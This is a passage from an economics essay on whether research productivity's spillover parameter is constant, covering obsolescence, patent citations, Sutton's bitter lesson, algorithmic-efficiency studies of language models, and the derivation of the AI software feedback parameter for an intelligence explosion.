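growth rate of g_A = λ·g_R − [1 − φ(A)]·g_A

On a balanced growth path the left side is zero, and g_R and g_A are constant. Because the stock of knowledge keeps rising, the right side can stay at zero only if φ(A) has the same value at every level A passes through. Only a power function has this property.

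Nothing about knowledge itself requires the spillover parameter to be constant. Jones calls the standard function elegant but sees little reason to believe it is correct. In his view, research productivity need not change smoothly or always in the same direction as ideas accumulate. One discovery may solve a whole series of old puzzles, as he thought decoding the human genome might. Progress can also stall for a long time, as it has in cutting the travel time from New York to San Francisco.

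Jones also notes that the condition for steady growth applies only in the long run. φ could therefore vary for a century and then settle down without contradicting the theory, so the condition is of little help in forecasting the next twenty years.

American growth has been steady for a long time, which is some evidence that φ has not changed much. But growth could also have stayed steady if φ changed and there was an offsetting change in the growth rate of research effort. If λ is 1, knowledge grows by 2 per cent a year when φ is 0 and research effort grows by 2 per cent a year, and also when φ is −1 and effort grows by 4 per cent.

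### Ceilings, instruments and the mix of fields

Some technologies have a physical limit. An engine can't turn more than all of its fuel's energy into work, and a computation can't take less than some minimum number of steps. A simple way to add a ceiling, A_max, is

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·(1 − A/A_max)·R^λ

The local value of φ is then lower than the exponent by A/(A_max − A). If the exponent is 0.5, the local value is 0.49 when knowledge is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, 0.39 at 10 per cent, −0.5 at 50 per cent and −8.5 at 90 per cent. Researchers would see almost no change over most of the doublings of knowledge, and then the field would go from clear standing on shoulders to severe fishing-out within two or three more.

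MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, argue that AI systems improving their own software must eventually reach such a plateau, since no feedback loop can accelerate forever. They think the limit is far away. They very roughly estimate that language models need 100,000 times as much computation to learn as a human brain uses by adulthood, and they expect the best possible software to be well beyond the brain's efficiency. A 100,000-fold gain is between 16 and 17 doublings. If the ceiling were at exactly that gain, φ in the equation above would fall by less than 0.1 during the first 13 doublings. Past data on AI software could therefore show a stable φ without revealing the ceiling.

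New instruments and methods can work in the other direction. The microscope made many biological discoveries easier at once. In the equation, it raised θ, the general productivity of research, without changing the exponent. An economist with only one series each for A and R can't easily distinguish a change in θ from a change in the exponent. Suppose that better instruments raise θ by 1 per cent a year while knowledge grows by 1.6 per cent. Treating θ as constant then makes β look 1/1.6, or about 0.6, lower than it is, and φ higher by the same amount. If instruments stop improving, φ will appear to fall by about 0.6 even though the effect of past knowledge on research has not changed.

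The chess engine Stockfish had a jump in efficiency of this kind in 2020, when its developers added neural networks. Erdil and colleagues handle this by allowing random jumps in their statistical model while keeping β constant. They warn that a model with only small, regular fluctuations can give biased estimates for such a series. Allowing jumps is a sensible way to treat a rare event, but it counts a change of method as good luck, when it might instead be the start of a period with a different φ.

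A shift in the mix of fields can change an economy's φ even when each field's φ is fixed. For example, an economy might have two fields, both with λ at 1 and research effort growing by 4 per cent a year. In the first, β is 1 and knowledge grows by 4 per cent. In the second, β is 4 and knowledge grows by 1 per cent. If the first field makes up a fifth of the economy, total growth is 1.6 per cent and the economy's β appears to be 2.5. If the first field's share falls to zero, growth drops to 1 per cent and the economy's β rises to 4.

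Fast-improving fields do tend to shrink when people don't buy much more of a product as it gets cheaper. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite American agriculture, which employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and now produces less than 1 per cent of GDP. The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence in Science* points out that adding new industries can also make total research productivity seem to fall, even if it is stable within each industry. β would then seem unusually high in a decade when many industries started.

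### Growth that depends on the logarithm of effort

Other functions are possible, and the choice between them matters most when research effort moves far outside its past range. For most of their analysis, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the power function with λ at 0.75 and β at 2.4. But they worry that a huge number of AI researchers would run out of tasks that can be done in parallel and would have to wait for experiments that must follow one another. They therefore also try

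g_A = θ·ln R

and credit the economist Phil Trammell with the point. The growth rate here doesn't depend on A at all, so the function contains no fishing-out and φ is 1. What varies is λ, which equals 1/ln R and falls as effort rises.

In the logarithmic version, MacAskill and Moorhouse choose the units of R so that λ is 0.75 today, and then multiply research effort by ten million. λ falls to about 0.06, and productivity growth rises from 1.5 per cent a year to 19.6 per cent, a factor of 13. With a constant λ of 0.75 and φ still at 1, the factor would be about 178,000. A factor of 13 is still above the tenfold rise in growth that they define as a century of progress in a decade, but they concede that this version makes the forecast much less clear, especially if fishing-out is put back in.

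The function is useful as a cautious assumption about the future, but it can't describe the past. It gives zero growth when R is 1, and today's R in these units is about 3.8. If effort has grown by 4 per cent a year, the function implies that knowledge was shrinking until 33 years ago.

A change in λ can look like fishing-out. If effort rises tenfold from today's level, growth rises 2.7-fold under the logarithmic function but 5.6-fold under a constant λ of 0.75. An economist who holds λ at 0.75 would attribute the shortfall to the larger stock of knowledge and report a φ below 1.

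Jones describes an earlier use of the logarithm in growth theory, a 1988 model by Ronald Lee in which technology grows in proportion to the logarithm of population and φ is again 1. With that choice, the equations for population and technology over thousands of years have an exact solution. Jones thinks the simplifications may go too far, because population growth in the model accelerates without end. His own model of the same history uses a power function with a constant φ below 1 and a birth rate that eventually falls. He had to solve it numerically, but it reproduces both the long stagnation before the Industrial Revolution and the steady growth of the twentieth century.

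A constant φ is therefore compatible with the broad outline of thousands of years of history. This test is weaker than it sounds, because the income figures before 1500 are based on an assumption of no growth, and the fall in birth rates accounts for much of the fit in the later period.

### Cycles from a constant φ

Research productivity can also rise and fall repeatedly while φ stays the same. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) studies an economy that saves a fixed share of its output and spends part of the savings on research. New knowledge depends on existing knowledge raised to a constant power, which may be negative. In each period, a fraction δ of the old knowledge becomes obsolete.

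Suppose that φ is strongly negative and knowledge happens to be above its balanced path. Discoveries become so hard that they no longer replace what becomes obsolete, and the stock falls below the path. Discoveries are then easy, and the stock overshoots again. The mechanism is clearest in a stripped-down version with constant research inputs, where the balanced level of knowledge is set to 1:

next period's A = (1 − δ)·A + δ·A^φ

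Suppose δ is 0.6 and knowledge starts 10 per cent above its balanced level. If φ is −1, knowledge is 1.5 per cent below that level after one period and 0.3 per cent above it after two, so the disturbance dies out. If φ is −2.5, knowledge is 9 per cent below the balanced level after one period and 12 per cent above it after two, so the swings grow.

In this version, the economy does not settle down if δ·(1 − φ) is greater than 2. The full model of Le Van and colleagues is less prone to this, because more knowledge also raises output and therefore research spending, which offsets part of the negative effect. They prove that cycles of two periods exist in a special case, and cycles of any length under a stronger condition, though the economy need not converge to them. They call their parameter values a "theoretical stress test" and do not claim that they describe a real economy.

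Real economies probably don't satisfy the condition. Erdil and colleagues report that Bloom and colleagues put the American β at 3.1 in the published version of their study, instead of the working paper's 3.4. That makes φ −2.1, so δ would have to exceed about 0.65. If a period is a year, nearly two thirds of all knowledge would have to become obsolete every year. The figure is less implausible if a period is several decades, but then all the discoveries of a generation would have to depend on the knowledge that existed at its start. The model is more useful as a warning about method. If an economist divided the history of an economy like the model's into short periods and fitted a separate φ to each without allowing for obsolescence, the estimates would vary widely even though the true φ was constant.

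### Estimating β one period at a time

The obvious test of constancy is to estimate β separately for each decade and compare the results. Rearranging the equation for the growth rate of g_A gives

β = (λ·g_R − growth rate of g_A)/g_A

where each rate is an average over the period. The second term in the numerator is the annual percentage change in the growth rate itself, which is zero when growth is steady.

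Suppose λ is 1 and research effort grows by 4 per cent a year. Steady knowledge growth of 1.6 per cent a year then gives a β of 2.5, while steady growth of 1.0 per cent gives a β of 4.0. This difference of 0.6 percentage points in growth lowers φ from −1.5 to −3.

Differences of that size can easily arise by chance. Productivity rises and falls with the business cycle, and Erdil and colleagues note that American TFP was lower in 1983 than in 1976. If growth in a typical year differs from its long-run average by 1.5 percentage points, and the years are independent, the ten-year average has a standard error of about 0.5 points. If an economy's true growth rate is 1.4 per cent, its measured growth over a decade could then easily be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.3 per cent. The corresponding estimates of β would range from 8.5 to 1.7.

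That calculation leaves out the second term, which causes even more trouble. Suppose β rises from 2.5 to 4 at the start of a decade. Growth falls gradually towards its new long-run rate, from 1.60 to 1.34 per cent over the ten years, and averages 1.45 per cent. Leaving out the second term gives an estimate of 2.8 for β, which misses most of the rise, while including it gives the correct 4.0. But the second term depends on the growth rates at the beginning and end of the decade, and nobody can measure those precisely. If the economist puts the final growth rate at 1.7 per cent instead of 1.34, the estimate drops to 2.3, and β seems to have fallen.

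Errors in measuring research effort add to this. At these growth rates, overstating the growth of effort by 1 percentage point raises the estimated β by 0.6 to 1. If a statistical agency widens its definition of research in one decade, the estimated φ can therefore change even if the true φ is constant.

### What the sub-periods show

Jones gives enough figures to try the method on the American economy. Income per person grew by 2.20 per cent a year in the 1950s and 1960s and by 1.74 per cent after 1970. The number of researchers in the G5 countries rose about eightfold between 1950 and 1993. The table gives the formula's results with λ at 1, assuming steady growth within each period, for two possible timings of the eightfold increase. Knowledge is measured here by income per person, so the values should be compared only with each other.

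| Growth of research effort | β, 1950–1970 | β, 1970–1993 | Apparent change in φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.8% a year throughout | 2.2 | 2.8 | −1.2 to −1.8 |
| 7.5% a year, then 2.5% | 3.4 | 1.4 | −2.4 to −0.4 |

Fishing-out became somewhat worse if research effort grew evenly, but much milder if effort grew fast at first and slowly later. Ha and Howitt found that growth in the number of researchers slowed by more than two thirds, which is closer to the second pattern, but part of their early series is interpolated. Whether φ rose or fell therefore depends on when research effort increased, and the early data on this are poor.

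More recent American data have the same problem with the other variable. In a 2017 draft, Bloom, Jones and colleagues mention a debate about whether the slow growth of the preceding decade was a temporary result of the financial crisis. Robert Gordon argued that the fast growth of 1996 to 2004 had been the exception. Bloom and colleagues took no side, since a lasting slowdown would only strengthen their case that research productivity has fallen. But a test of constancy depends on the answer. If TFP grew by 2 per cent a year in the boom and by 0.5 per cent afterwards, while effort grew by 4 per cent throughout, β would rise from 2 to 8. Treating both rates as temporary departures from an average would leave β unchanged.

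The conclusion is firmer for computer chips because their density grew so fast, by about 35 per cent a year. Dividing by 35 instead of 1.4 means that errors in the growth of effort matter little. If effort had grown by 4 per cent a year in one decade and 10 per cent in another, β would have been 0.11 and 0.29, and φ would have stayed between about 0.7 and 0.9. φ for chips cannot have changed much as long as density kept growing at close to that rate.

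Cancer research is the best candidate for a real reversal. Years of life saved per publication or trial rose until the mid-1980s and fell afterwards. If λ is 1 and θ was constant, φ was above 0 in the first period and below 0 in the second. But a constant θ is doubtful in medicine, where a few new treatments or a screening programme can raise the results of all current research for some years.

Evidence from other countries consists of long-run averages, not figures for separate decades. Boeing and Hünermund (2020), in *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?*, repeated the American study of firms with three decades of data from Germany and China. *Is there a slowdown in research productivity?* (2023), a later essay by the same two economists, reports that research productivity fell by an average of 5.2 per cent a year in Germany and 23.8 per cent in China. At these rates, it halves in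 about 13 years in Germany, as in the American economy as a whole, and in about three years in China.

The gap between Germany and China need not mean that φ differs between them. The two countries would have the same β if knowledge in Chinese firms grew 4.6 times as fast as in German ones. Part of the Chinese decline may also come from catching up. Firms that begin far behind the frontier can copy foreign technology cheaply, and each success leaves less to copy. This is a kind of fishing-out, but it ends when the firms reach the frontier, so φ measured during catch-up is of little use for predicting what happens afterwards.

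Something similar happened earlier in Japan, where the number of researchers rose while productivity growth fell. Both changes raise β in the formula. But if growth slowed because the postwar recovery had ended, as Jones thought, the high β isn't a lasting feature of Japanese research.

### How much data a break test needs

A structural-break test asks whether a parameter differs before and after some date by more than chance would explain. Data on the American economy provide very little evidence for such a test. Erdil and colleagues could not reject the hypothesis that λ is 0, which would mean that research effort has no effect on productivity. Their test gave a p-value of 0.13, and when they refitted the model to 100 artificial samples, the estimate of λ was negative in six. Since 66 years of data are not enough to establish that research affects productivity, we can't expect them to show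 that its relation to past knowledge changed halfway through.

β can be estimated more precisely if one assumes that λ is 1, because the data determine the ratio λ/β fairly well. Erdil and colleagues' estimate of 0.25 for this ratio, with a standard error of 0.06, then corresponds to a β of about 4 with a standard error of about 0.9. Splitting the series in two makes the standard error for each half at least 1.4 times as large. The two values of β would then have to differ by about 3.5 for the difference to be statistically significant, so a rise from 2.5 to 4 would be far too small to detect.

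The last column of the table gives the years of data needed on each side of the break for an 80 per cent chance of detecting it at the 5 per cent significance level. The table assumes that λ is 1, that research effort grows by exactly 4 per cent a year, and that annual productivity growth fluctuates independently by 1.5 percentage points around its average.

| Change in β | Change in steady growth | Years needed before and after |
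|---|---|---|
| 2 to 2.5 | 2.0% to 1.6% | 221 |
| 2.5 to 4 | 1.6% to 1.0% | 98 |
| 2 to 4 | 2.0% to 1.0% | 35 |
| 2 to 8 | 2.0% to 0.5% | 16 |

These figures are optimistic because they are based on the assumptions that growth moves to its new rate immediately and that the economist knows the date of the break in advance. After a rise in β from 2.5 to 4, growth takes about 12 years to get halfway to its new rate. An economist who tries every possible date and reports the most striking one needs a stricter standard, because some date will always look unusual.

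For a whole economy, then, the data are too imprecise for a test that finds no break to show that φ is constant. Suppose that measured growth averaged 1.4 per cent in each of two 33-year periods. The 95 per cent interval for the difference would still extend to about 0.7 percentage points in either direction. The true rates could have been 1.76 and 1.04 per cent, with β rising from 2.3 to 3.8. Economists who run such tests would do better to report the largest change in φ consistent with the data than only that they found no significant change.

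A change in β can be detected much sooner in a fast-moving field. For chips, with research effort growing by 7 per cent a year, a rise in β from 0.2 to 0.3 would eventually cut the annual growth of density from 35 to 23 per cent. Even if annual growth fluctuated by 10 percentage points, about 12 years of data before the change and another 12 after growth had adjusted would be enough to detect it. A 43-year record without a break would therefore be real evidence that β had been stable, at least for changes that large.

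The number of years studied is a poor guide to how thoroughly anyone has tested a constant φ, because φ(A) depends on the stock of knowledge and not on the date. American TFP grew by 1.41 per cent a year between 1948 and 2014, or only about 1.3 doublings in total. Transistor density doubled about 21 times in a shorter period. Algorithmic efficiency in AI has improved about threefold a year by the estimate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use, so it grows more in one year than TFP did in 66.

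Forecasts for AI software also cover much more growth than the TFP record. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's rapid scenario, efficiency rises a billionfold in a decade, or about 30 doublings. Using one value of φ throughout assumes that it stays constant over that whole range, which can barely be tested with TFP data. The chip record comes closest to covering the range, but it spans fewer doublings and concerns a technology with different physical limits.

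## Obsolete knowledge and the bitter lesson in AI research

The idea production function treats every discovery as permanent. In practice some knowledge stops being useful to researchers, as much expertise in vacuum tubes did when engineers moved to transistors. Unlike fishing-out, this obsolescence takes away part of what researchers were standing on. A loss term, like the one in Le Van and colleagues' model of innovation cycles, separates the two effects:

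dA/dt = θ·A^φ·R^λ − δ·A

Here A counts only knowledge that is still useful, and δ is the share lost each year.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and the useful stock is 100. Researchers add 4 units a year and 2 become obsolete, so the stock grows by 2. With a stock 1 per cent larger, the same researchers would add 4.02 units and 2.02 would become obsolete. The net gain is still 2, so an economist who ignores δ will conclude that φ is 0. If researchers added 6 units and 4 became obsolete, φ would appear to be −0.5. In general, with research effort fixed,

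apparent φ = φ − (1 − φ)·δ/g_A

where g_A is the net growth rate. Obsolescence also puts a ceiling on what a fixed research staff can achieve. In the first example, the useful stock stops growing once it has quadrupled, because researchers then only replace what becomes obsolete.

The error disappears when φ is 1, so constant obsolescence cannot make Romer's value look like a different one. It also disappears on a balanced growth path, where knowledge grows at λ·g_R/(1 − φ) whatever the value of δ. It matters when growth is slowing or when δ changes. Suppose φ is 0, λ is 1 and research effort grows by 2 per cent a year for 90 years. If δ is constant, knowledge also grows by 2 per cent a year. If δ climbs steadily from 3 to 11 per cent, knowledge grows by only about 1 per cent a year on average. Dividing the growth of effort by the growth of knowledge then gives a β of 2, which makes φ appear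 to be −1.

### Obsolescence in patent citations

Those values of δ are close to the ones that Caballero and Jaffe (1993), in *How High Are the Giants' Shoulders*, estimated for the twentieth century. They took a random sample of one in every hundred patents granted in the United States from 1975 to 1992, which gave them 12,592 patents, and traced more than 80,000 citations to earlier patents. For each pair of years from 1900 onwards, they calculated how likely a patent from the later year was to cite one from the earlier year. They then explained these rates as a product of three factors:

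citation rate = potency × share not yet obsolete × share already known

Potency is how much the ideas of a given year help later inventors in general. The second factor falls with the number of inventions made since then. The third rises as years pass, because news of an invention takes time to spread. Caballero and Jaffe also allowed for changes in citing habits and in the number of ideas in an average patent.

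They found that knowledge spreads quickly, with an average lag of one to two years. Obsolescence averaged about 7 per cent a year, but rose from about 3 per cent at the start of the century to between 10 and 12 per cent in 1990. Half of a body of knowledge becomes obsolete in 23 years at a rate of 3 per cent, and in a little over six years at 11 per cent. This rate is separate from the rate at which old products lose their market, since chemists can still learn from a drug that no longer sells. As its products lost their market, a firm that stopped inventing lost about 4 per cent of its value a year relative to its industry, and about 25 per cent in the drug industry.

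Ideas appear to become obsolete because of new inventions, not the passage of time. When Caballero and Jaffe measured the distance between two patents by the number of inventions made between them instead of by years, their model's squared errors fell by about 30 per cent. δ therefore rises when research speeds up, and treating it as constant is only an approximation. In their model, an economy that invents twice as fast also loses old ideas twice as fast, which offsets the benefit of the new ideas to its researchers. The researchers end up somewhat less productive, because more of the latest ideas have yet to reach them.

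The potency of ideas also fell. Caballero and Jaffe estimated that, after allowing for obsolescence, an average idea from the start of the twentieth century had helped later inventors about five times as much as a recent one. As a result, the useful stock of knowledge shrank by about 30 per cent between 1960 and 1990, which should have reduced research productivity by the same proportion, or about 1.2 per cent a year. Bloom and colleagues measured a decline of 5.3 per cent a year for the American economy over a longer period. If the two figures are comparable, most of that decline has some other cause.

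The estimate also depends on how we interpret the rise in citations from 5.0 per patent in 1975 to 7.6 in 1992. Caballero and Jaffe attribute it mainly to changes in citing practice, since computer searches had made earlier patents easier to find. If inventors were instead using more old knowledge, the stock of useful knowledge would have grown after 1975. They reply that research productivity showed no such increase. That is reasonable, but it uses research productivity to choose how to measure the knowledge stock, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks.

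### Sutton's argument

AI researchers have their own debate about obsolete knowledge, which began with *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a computer scientist known for his work on reinforcement learning. Sutton argues that the available computation hardly changes during a typical research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. Over a longer period, however, computation becomes vastly cheaper, and methods that can use it overtake the ones that rely on human knowledge. The two such methods he names are search, in which a program tries a great many possibilities, and learning.

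His examples come from four fields:

- In chess, most researchers had tried to use human understanding of the game, but the program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search.
- In Go, researchers put enormous effort into avoiding search. Some twenty years after the chess match, programs succeeded by combining search with learning from games against themselves.
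- In speech recognition, entrants to a competition in the 1970s used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract. Statistical methods that did much more computation beat them, and deep learning later went further in the same direction.
- In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs to look for edges, simple solid shapes or hand-designed image features. Neural networks that learn their own features replaced all of these.

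Sutton does not discuss growth models, but his argument has consequences for both φ and δ. At first, knowledge of a task helps the next few projects, which is the standing-on-shoulders effect. In the long run, he writes, it "plateaus and even inhibits further progress", which corresponds to a φ that falls and eventually turns negative. Built-in knowledge inhibits progress partly because time spent on it is not spent on general methods, and partly because it makes a program too complicated to benefit from more computation. When a general method outperforms the specialized ones, there is a burst of obsolescence as most of the old expertise loses its use within a few years.

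A measure of algorithmic efficiency would not capture that loss, because efficiency rises when a better method arrives, even if the method makes many earlier papers useless. Looking at the same breakthrough, an economist who measured A by efficiency would see a sudden improvement in θ, while one who counted papers would see a large stock of knowledge that contributed little to it.

The four cases are good evidence that this has happened more than once, but weak evidence of how much of AI's accumulated knowledge it affects, because Sutton chose fields in which general methods had won. Brooks (2019) replied to the essay within a week, in *A Better Lesson*, and how widely Sutton's argument applies is still an open question. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation combined with general methods keeps winning, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning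 for this to continue.

### What researchers kept

Sutton's lesson is about the knowledge researchers build into a system, whereas φ covers everything they know. That includes search and learning algorithms, which people also had to discover and which later researchers reuse. Sutton himself says that modern vision networks still use convolution, which applies the same small filter across the whole image. This design reflects the human insight that an object looks much the same wherever it appears. Competitions like the one in speech recognition also remain useful after the losing methods are abandoned, because a shared test lets researchers compare approaches.

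Language models provide a more recent example. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find out where the previous decade's efficiency gains had come from. Their "modern" model is a Transformer, a neural network design from 2017. They trained it on a standard collection of web text, using a version of Adam, a well-established optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's weights). They also used scaling laws, equations that predict a model's performance from its size, training data and training computation.

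Scaling laws show how part of a discovery can become obsolete while the rest remains useful. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a recipe for dividing computation between a larger model and more data. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that the recipe gave too little weight to data. Later work traced the error partly to the small size of Kaplan's models. Researchers dropped the recipe but kept the method of fitting scaling laws, which they had used to find the mistake.

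This is consistent with Sutton's lesson, since optimisers and scaling laws are not knowledge about language. But it counts against treating the lesson as evidence that φ is low for AI research as a whole. The knowledge that became obsolete was mostly about particular tasks, while knowledge about how to train and test systems accumulated. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a better optimiser, one example of this accumulated knowledge, improved efficiency less than twofold. Efficiency may understate the optimiser's value, however, because they found that Transformers trained with an older one were notably less stable.

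### Computation as the missing input

A rival explanation of the same history is that computation used to be expensive. General methods need a lot of it, so expert knowledge was a sensible substitute until the price fell. On this view, the older knowledge was never the problem, and an economist who omits computation from the equation will attribute its effects to ideas. The experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support this explanation.

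Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language models 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. To see which innovations were responsible, Gundlach and colleagues first replaced individual components of a small Transformer with older versions and measured how much more computation the model then needed. Most components made less than a twofold difference. All the changes they tested, including the switch to the Transformer from an older design called the LSTM, gave a combined gain of 7.9-fold, while multiplying the separate gains would have predicted 21.7-fold. The improvements overlapped, which is one way further proportional improvements can get harder.

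Adding published estimates for other innovations, including better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which left a factor of about 290 unexplained. Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to 29 million parameters, and found that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. By their fitted curves, the advantage grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's training computation. The gap between Transformers with and without the improvements made since 2017 hardly grew with scale.

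Extending the curves to the computation used for leading models in 2023, about 10^22 arithmetic operations, gives these gains over the LSTM:

| Source of gain | Gain in efficiency | Depends on scale? |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer | 352-fold | Yes |
| Better division between model size and data | 3.7-fold | Yes |
| Other innovations | 2.6-fold | Hardly |
| Total | about 3,360-fold | |

The two scale-dependent changes account for 88 per cent of the total gain, measured in logarithms. For a model trained with 10^16 operations, the total gain is only about 20-fold.

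The difference is large enough to change the sign of φ. Suppose research effort rose 40-fold over the same 11 years, growth was steady and λ is 1. Then β is ln 40/ln 3,360, or 0.45, for leading models and ln 40/ln 20, or 1.23, for small ones. The same researchers and discoveries give a φ of 0.55 for leading models and −0.23 for small ones. Leaving out computation therefore tends to make φ look too high for leading models, and also biases estimates of r.

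Choosing an old model for comparison has a similar effect. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers that all use the same improvement, mixture of experts, and differ only in how much computation goes into training them. Their algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 per cent a year when measured against an LSTM, but stays at twice that of an ordinary Transformer when measured against one. The comparison with the LSTM therefore shows rapid progress even though the series contains no new discoveries.

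The gains' dependence on scale is much more certain than their size. The frontier figures come from extending the curves to tens of thousands of times more computation than the largest experiments used. Even with the curves fixed at a point inside the experimental range, the total gain would be 485-fold if the difference between their slopes were 25 per cent smaller, and 35,860-fold if it were 25 per cent larger. Researchers have also put much less work into training large LSTMs than large Transformers, so better settings for LSTMs might narrow the gap. But in the fits that Gundlach and colleagues tried, the scale-dependent changes remained the largest source of progress.

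Their results also revise Caballero and Jaffe's patent-based account of obsolescence, in which old knowledge loses its value as new ideas arrive. Much of the LSTM's disadvantage came later, as computation grew, without any further discovery. Someone who trains very small models loses less than tenfold by using an LSTM, whereas a leading developer would lose several hundredfold.

### When computation stops growing

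If new algorithms pay off mainly at large scale, progress could stall when training computation stops growing, even if research continues. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately extreme case. The usual assumption is that capability equals A·T, where T is training computation, so a better algorithm can always make up for less computation. In their alternative,

capability = min(A, T)·T

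The function min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T. Better algorithms have their full effect on capability while A is below T, and no effect once A is above T.

| Algorithms (A) | Training computation (T) | Capability if A·T | Capability if min(A, T)·T |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 20 | 10 | 200 | 100 |
| 40 | 10 | 400 | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 800 | 400 |

With T fixed at 10, capability cannot exceed T², or 100, however good the algorithms become. When computation doubles in the last row, capability quadruples, because the extra computation also lets researchers use algorithms they had already found.

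An economist who inferred algorithmic efficiency by dividing capability by computation would get 5, 10, 10, 10 and 20 for the five rows. Researchers doubled A twice while this estimate stayed at 10, and they discovered nothing in the last step, when it rose to 20. The economist would mistakenly see severe fishing-out followed by a sudden breakthrough. Automated AI researchers might find much better algorithms, but they would face the same ceiling, and large gains in capability would have to wait for more training computation.

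But the ceiling may be partly a result of past choices. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers developed algorithms suited to large scale because computation was growing. If computation had been fixed, they would have had more reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small training runs, as academic laboratories do to some extent today. Economists use the term "directed technical change" for this shift in research towards whatever is most useful given the available resources.

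Gundlach and colleagues point out, however, that an innovation that matters at large scale may look unimpressive in a small test, so researchers short of computation may fail to recognise it. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) say in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that the evidence is mixed on whether computation would hold back software progress. The 20-fold gain at small scale is the best available indication of what researchers can achieve without large training runs. It probably understates what they could have achieved if small models had been their main goal, but no experiment has yet measured by how much.

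## From the spillover parameter to the AI software feedback parameter

When AI systems do all the research, better AI software adds researchers, which it does not do by itself when people do the research. If new software needs half as much computation for the same work, a company can run twice as many AI researchers on the hardware it already has. Research effort then grows along with knowledge, so progress can accelerate even if φ is well below 1.

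### Deriving r

Let A stand for the quality of AI software, and suppose that the effective number of AI researchers is proportional to it, so that R = k·A. The constant k depends on the amount of hardware, which stays fixed. Putting this into the idea production function gives

dA/dt = θ·A^φ·(k·A)^λ = θ·k^λ·A^(λ+φ)

Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

g_A = θ·k^λ·A^(λ+φ−1)

Only A changes on the right-hand side. The growth rate therefore rises as software improves if λ + φ is above 1, and falls if λ + φ is below 1. As long as φ is below 1, the condition λ + φ > 1 is the same as

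r = λ/(1 − φ) = λ/β > 1

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, gives the same derivation in *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Ord traces the substitution to Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and later Hans Moravec, who applied it to AI systems that speed up progress in computer hardware.

Suppose φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.6, so r is 1.2. When software doubles, the larger stock of knowledge multiplies new knowledge per year by 1.41, as it would with human researchers. The doubled workforce multiplies it by a further 1.52. New knowledge per year is then 2.14 times as large, while the stock is twice as large, so the growth rate rises by 7 per cent. With a fixed human staff, the growth rate would have fallen by 29 per cent.

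Growth can accelerate slowly even when r is above 1. If the growth rate rises by 7 per cent each time software doubles, software must double ten times, a roughly thousandfold improvement, before the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling of software takes a year, all ten take about seven and a half years. The speed of the acceleration also depends on λ, because the exponent λ + φ − 1 equals λ·(1 − 1/r). A λ of 0.3 and a φ of 0.75 also make r 1.2, but the growth rate takes twenty doublings of software to double.

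If λ is 1, φ only has to exceed 0, so whether AI would accelerate its own software depends on whether past knowledge helps research on balance. If λ is above 1, φ can be negative. For example, a λ of 1.3 and a φ of −0.2 add up to 1.1. A λ above 1 would mean that twice as many researchers produce more than twice as much, perhaps because they can specialise. Most models rule this out and allow only for duplication.

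If φ is above 1, β is negative, which makes r negative. This is misleading, because progress would accelerate even with a fixed human staff. The condition λ + φ > 1 still gives the right answer.

### When research also needs experiments

AI researchers need computation to test their ideas as well as to think. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, combine the two inputs as

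R = L^α·E^(1−α)

where L is labour, whether human or AI, and E is computation for experiments. The exponent α is labour's share of research input. If companies minimise their costs, it is also labour's share of research spending.

With E fixed and L proportional to A, a 1 per cent improvement in software raises research effort by only α per cent. New knowledge per year is then proportional to A^(φ+αλ), so φ must exceed 1 − αλ. The last column of the table uses Davidson and Houlden's median assumptions.

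| Assumption | φ must exceed | With λ = 0.6 and α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed number of human researchers | 1 | 1 |
| AI labour is the only input | 1 − λ | 0.4 |
| AI labour has a share α, experiments are fixed | 1 − αλ | 0.7 |
| AI labour and experiments both scale with software | 1 − λ (0 if λ is 1) | 0.4 |
| AI labour and fixed experiments are strict complements | 1 | 1 |

Strict complements are inputs useful only in fixed proportions, like buses and drivers. Once a company has more AI researchers than its experiments can keep busy, further researchers add nothing, and the threshold is the same as for a fixed human staff. With λ at 0.6, a φ of 0.5 leads to acceleration in the second and fourth rows and a slowdown in the others.

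Published values of r are comparable only if the studies treat experiments in the same way. Davidson and Houlden define r as αλ/β. With a φ of 0.5, their r is 0.6, whereas λ/β is 1.2. Ord uses r for the exponent λ + φ, which is 1.1 here. The threshold is 1 under all three definitions, but the meaning of any other value depends on the definition.

### How far labour can replace experiments

A good researcher may learn from a small experiment what others would need a large one to find out, but some ideas may need a large test no matter who proposes them. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI companies can replace workers with computation, or computation with workers. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, ε (epsilon). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of computation, a company that minimises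 its costs will use ε per cent more computation per worker.

The table shows how research effort responds when AI labour grows and experiments stay fixed, with α at 0.5.

| ε | Effort after labour grows 100-fold | Effort after labour grows a millionfold | φ must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | × 30 | × 250,000 | 1 − λ |
| 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 | 1 − αλ |
| 0.5 | × 1.98 | × 2 | 1 |
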